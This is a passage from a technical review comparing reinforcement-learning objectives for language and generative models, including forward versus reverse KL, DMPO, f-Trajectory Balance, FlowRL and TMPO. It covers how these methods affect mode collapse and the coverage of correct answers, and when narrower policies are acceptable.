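| Correct, 16 times too common | −0.94 | −0.75 | −0.003 |
| Correct, at the right rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 16 times too rare | 10 (15 without the cap) | 3 | 0.003 |

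At α = 0.999, the reward is practically the ordinary pass/fail reward shifted down by 1. At α = 0, a correct answer that the policy overuses scores almost as low as a wrong one, so training does less to replace mistakes with common correct answers.

The method needs the reference model's probability for each answer and its pass rate on each problem, which it estimates from the training samples. In the Lean test described earlier, each model had 256 attempts at each of 200 new theorems. In the table, a theorem is "reliable" if at least 80% of attempts proved it, "lost" if only the starting model proved it, and "gained" if only the trained model did.

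| Training | Reliable before | Reliable after | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 56 | 137 | 24 | 3 |
| α = 0.999 | 64 | 132 | 16 | 6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 56 | 90 | 3 | 4 |
| α = 0.25 | 64 | 90 | 3 | 7 |

The starting counts differ between comparisons, so gaps of a few theorems mean little. GRPO without a penalty proved about 76% of the theorems at least once, down from 86%, which is a bigger loss than the 82% to 88% range given earlier for these models suggests. But it reliably proved 81 more theorems. The untrained model overtook it at about 16 attempts per theorem, so the GRPO model is still better for someone planning fewer attempts.

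GRPO with a β of 0.1 kept about as much coverage as α = 0.25 did, although it still minimizes a reverse KL. A stronger KL penalty may therefore achieve much of what changing the divergence does. Both settings lost most of the gain in reliability.

The test theorems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence comes from one task and one base model.

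The cap of 10 keeps training stable at low α, but it weakens the method when a mode has almost disappeared, so the method is better at keeping a behavior than at bringing one back. In the earlier example with two peaks, suppose the policy gives the small peak a probability of one in a million instead of 0.2. The slope is then 0.2 in magnitude for forward KL and 0.00001 for reverse KL. But the forward-KL slope comes from one sample in a million with a weight of about 200,000. Capping that weight at 10 reduces the average slope to about 0.00001, no better than reverse KL. If the policy still gave the small peak 1%, the capped slope would be about three times the reverse-KL slope.

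### Matching shares within a group of answers

Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, compares only the answers in one sampled group. For each answer i with reward r_i, it calculates two shares:

- the target share t_i, proportional to exp(r_i/T), where T is a temperature of around 1;
- the policy share s_i, proportional to exp(average log-probability per token of answer i).

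It adds the average of (t_i − s_i)², multiplied by a constant, to the GRPO loss. This requires only the rewards and log-probabilities that GRPO already uses.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long, but it also hides large differences in how often the policy produces each answer. If two 400-token answers differ by 0.01 nats per token, their policy shares differ by 1%, yet the policy produces one 55 times as often as the other. Matching these shares perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy samples answers in proportion to their exponentiated rewards, although the paper states that it does.

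DMPO's gain on the optimization puzzles described earlier depends on combining its matching loss with the GRPO loss. On the puzzles with images, the matching loss alone reached 38.5%, hardly more than GRPO alone, while the two together reached 43.1%.

The benefit was smaller in other tests. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics averaged 44.5% over six benchmarks with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO. Models trained only on picture puzzles and tested on seven visual reasoning benchmarks averaged 37.1% with DMPO and 36.8% with GRPO, compared with 34.8% for the untrained model. Ordinary GRPO therefore achieved nearly all of DMPO's improvement over the untrained model on these visual benchmarks.

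None of these scores counts distinct solutions. The DMPO policy also had lower entropy than the GRPO policy, which the paper interprets as confident reasoning with "structured diversity". Lower entropy doesn't prove that the policy lost solutions, but it makes wider coverage a less obvious explanation for the better scores.

### One family of losses for many divergences

Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, offer a way to change the divergence while leaving the target and the rest of the training alone. Their starting point is generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and aim to produce each one in proportion to its reward. The usual loss for these networks, trajectory balance, is the square of

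Δ = log π(y) − log p(y),

where p is the target. In the simplest case, where only one sequence of steps leads to each object, this is the policy's log-error on that object.

An f-divergence is the average over p of f(π/p), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Fawkes and Hartford prove that each such divergence has a matching loss,

L(Δ) = ∫ from 0 to Δ of [f′(e^t) − f′(1)] dt.

When the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the divergence. The next table compares the losses for an output the policy produces 20 times too rarely (Δ = −3) and one it produces 20 times too often (Δ = 3).

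| Divergence | Loss | Too rare | Too common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Hellinger | 2Δ + 4e^(−Δ/2) − 4 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| Reverse KL | Δ²/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pearson χ² | e^Δ − Δ − 1 | 2.0 | 16.1 |

Trainers can also use samples from other sources, such as an older policy or a different model, because every loss in the family is lowest when π equals p. But the samples must reach every region of the target, so someone still has to find the missing ones. If Z is unknown, the method estimates it from each batch.

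Fawkes and Hartford first tested the losses on a grid with a rewarded mode in each corner. Models trained with the forward-KL and Hellinger losses found all four modes, and found them faster than models trained with trajectory balance. Models trained with the Pearson loss stayed at the first mode they reached.

They then tuned an image generator to draw only even or only odd handwritten digits. A correct policy would draw each permitted digit equally often. The generator drew too many 0s and 6s when tuned with trajectory balance, and drew the digits more evenly with other losses in the family. Since the right proportions are known, these results are direct evidence about misallocation.

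In tests on three molecule-generation tasks, α = 0.75 gave more diverse molecules than trajectory balance, which corresponds to α = 1, while α = 1.2 led to mode collapse. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the best combination of diversity and reward on the task shown in detail.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* suggests using the same schedule to test why coverage disappears. If raising α gradually preserves more coverage than using a high α from the start, training dynamics must be partly responsible for the loss. The molecule result suggests they are, although training may have stopped before the final α had finished narrowing the policy.

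Fawkes and Hartford also tested language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using samples that were 50 updates old. They again found a trade-off, and the mode-covering losses produced more entropy. Entropy is a weaker measure than the even split of digits, for the reasons given earlier.

These tests also used a modified loss. At β = 0.005, rewards between 0 and 1 can produce factors up to e^200, so Fawkes and Hartford multiply Δ by β before applying the loss. This prevents overflow but also removes most of the difference between divergences for equally rewarded answers. If a correct answer is 20 times too rare, the original forward-KL loss raises its log-probability with a weight of 19, and the reverse-KL loss with a weight of 3. Once Δ is multiplied by 0.005, both weights are about 0.015. The choice of loss can still affect how training treats right and wrong answers,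 whose rewards differ by 1, but forward KL protects a disappearing correct answer little more than reverse KL does.

### A different target with the same reverse KL

*FlowRL* (2025) applies the GFlowNet idea to language models by matching the full distribution of rewards instead of maximizing them. It reports an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* objects that FlowRL still fits its Boltzmann target, in which probability grows exponentially with reward, by minimizing a reverse KL. In that paper's runs, FlowRL averaged 40.2% on mathematics, below GRPO's 42.5%.

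Fawkes and Hartford's theorem shows that the objection is correct about the direction of the divergence if the method applies a squared trajectory-balance loss to fresh samples. If the target also includes the reference model, the average gradient is proportional to that of ordinary KL-penalized training. Any advantage would then have to come from something else, such as a different β, less noisy gradients or older samples.

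It doesn't follow that the policy must collapse, because a flexible policy can still match a broad target by reverse KL.

The image-generation method in *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this. It also matches shares within a group, and the paper presents its objective as mode-covering. For each sampled image, the method multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by log(target share/policy share). The paper proves that the average of these factors, weighted by the target shares, equals the forward KL within the group. But the training loss weights the policy's own samples equally. Apart from clipping and a constant shared by the group, this weighting gives the reverse-KL gradient from the start of this report, with reward in place of negative energy.

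Li and colleagues report 9.1% more diversity on average than the best earlier methods, and the best scores on one composition test and one human preference test. Replacing reward maximization with a broader target may therefore widen a policy without changing the KL direction, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' emphasis on the target. The diversity measure uses distances between images, so it doesn't measure how many modes the policy covers.

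The conflicting FlowRL results don't settle the question of coverage either, because the headline figures measure accuracy and the two papers may have used different models, data and settings. A better comparison would hold the target and the samples fixed, change only the loss, and count distinct correct answers on new problems.

### Which mistake costs more

Whether to accept a narrower policy depends on how harmful an invalid output is compared with a missing one. In Dymetman's five-output example, the filtered model produces 7% invalid outputs but loses no valid behavior, while the single-answer policy makes no mistakes but has a missing mass of 0.80. If both kinds of harm grow in proportion to these numbers, the wider policy is better unless an invalid output is more than about 11 times as harmful as a missing one (0.80/0.07). The bigram model without a check produces invalid outputs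 61% of the time, so it is worth using only if an invalid output is at most roughly as harmful as a missing one.

For a calculation, such as the earlier one about sulfur atoms, missing one method does almost no harm. Learning only one route similarly does the robot little harm as long as both routes stay open. But if something blocks the left side, a policy that learned only to go left has no safe action.

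A search for new molecules is different because the first good result is rarely the goal. Valence Labs' *f-Trajectory Balance*, a blog post about Fawkes and Hartford's work, describes a company that has found one moderately promising molecule among up to 10^60 possible small ones. The company can make variants of that molecule or look for a better one among very different structures. Testing a candidate that fails wastes one synthesis and one test, but leaving a region unexplored could mean missing the only usable drug. Variety also protects against errors in the reward. If a model scores one chemical structure too highly and every candidate contains it, they may all fail.

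Wider coverage isn't best at every stage. Valence Labs reports that its best results came from policies that explored broadly at first and concentrated on good solutions later. A chemist who has already tested many structures may reasonably want a hundred close variants of the best one.

Contested advice is harder to judge. Suppose a thousand people ask whether to rent or buy a home, and both choices are defensible for most of them. A policy that always recommends buying gives most of them an acceptable answer, but it pushes all of them toward buying, and a person who asks only once can't tell that everyone gets the same advice.

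Matching the target's proportions wouldn't fully solve this. If the policy recommended renting to half of the people and buying to the other half, it would cover both modes, but each person would still see only one side. A single response that explains both options would serve them better. Lake and colleagues found responses of this kind in Llama 2's chat version.

A model must also keep excluding some advice, such as a dangerous dose of a medicine. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* acknowledges that its methods preserve diversity but follow the check less strictly. It describes this as low-risk for theorem proving but more concerning when developers train a model to follow particular policies or behaviors. Discarding bad outputs before anyone sees them would reduce the risk, but no program can check advice as reliably as Lean checks a proof.
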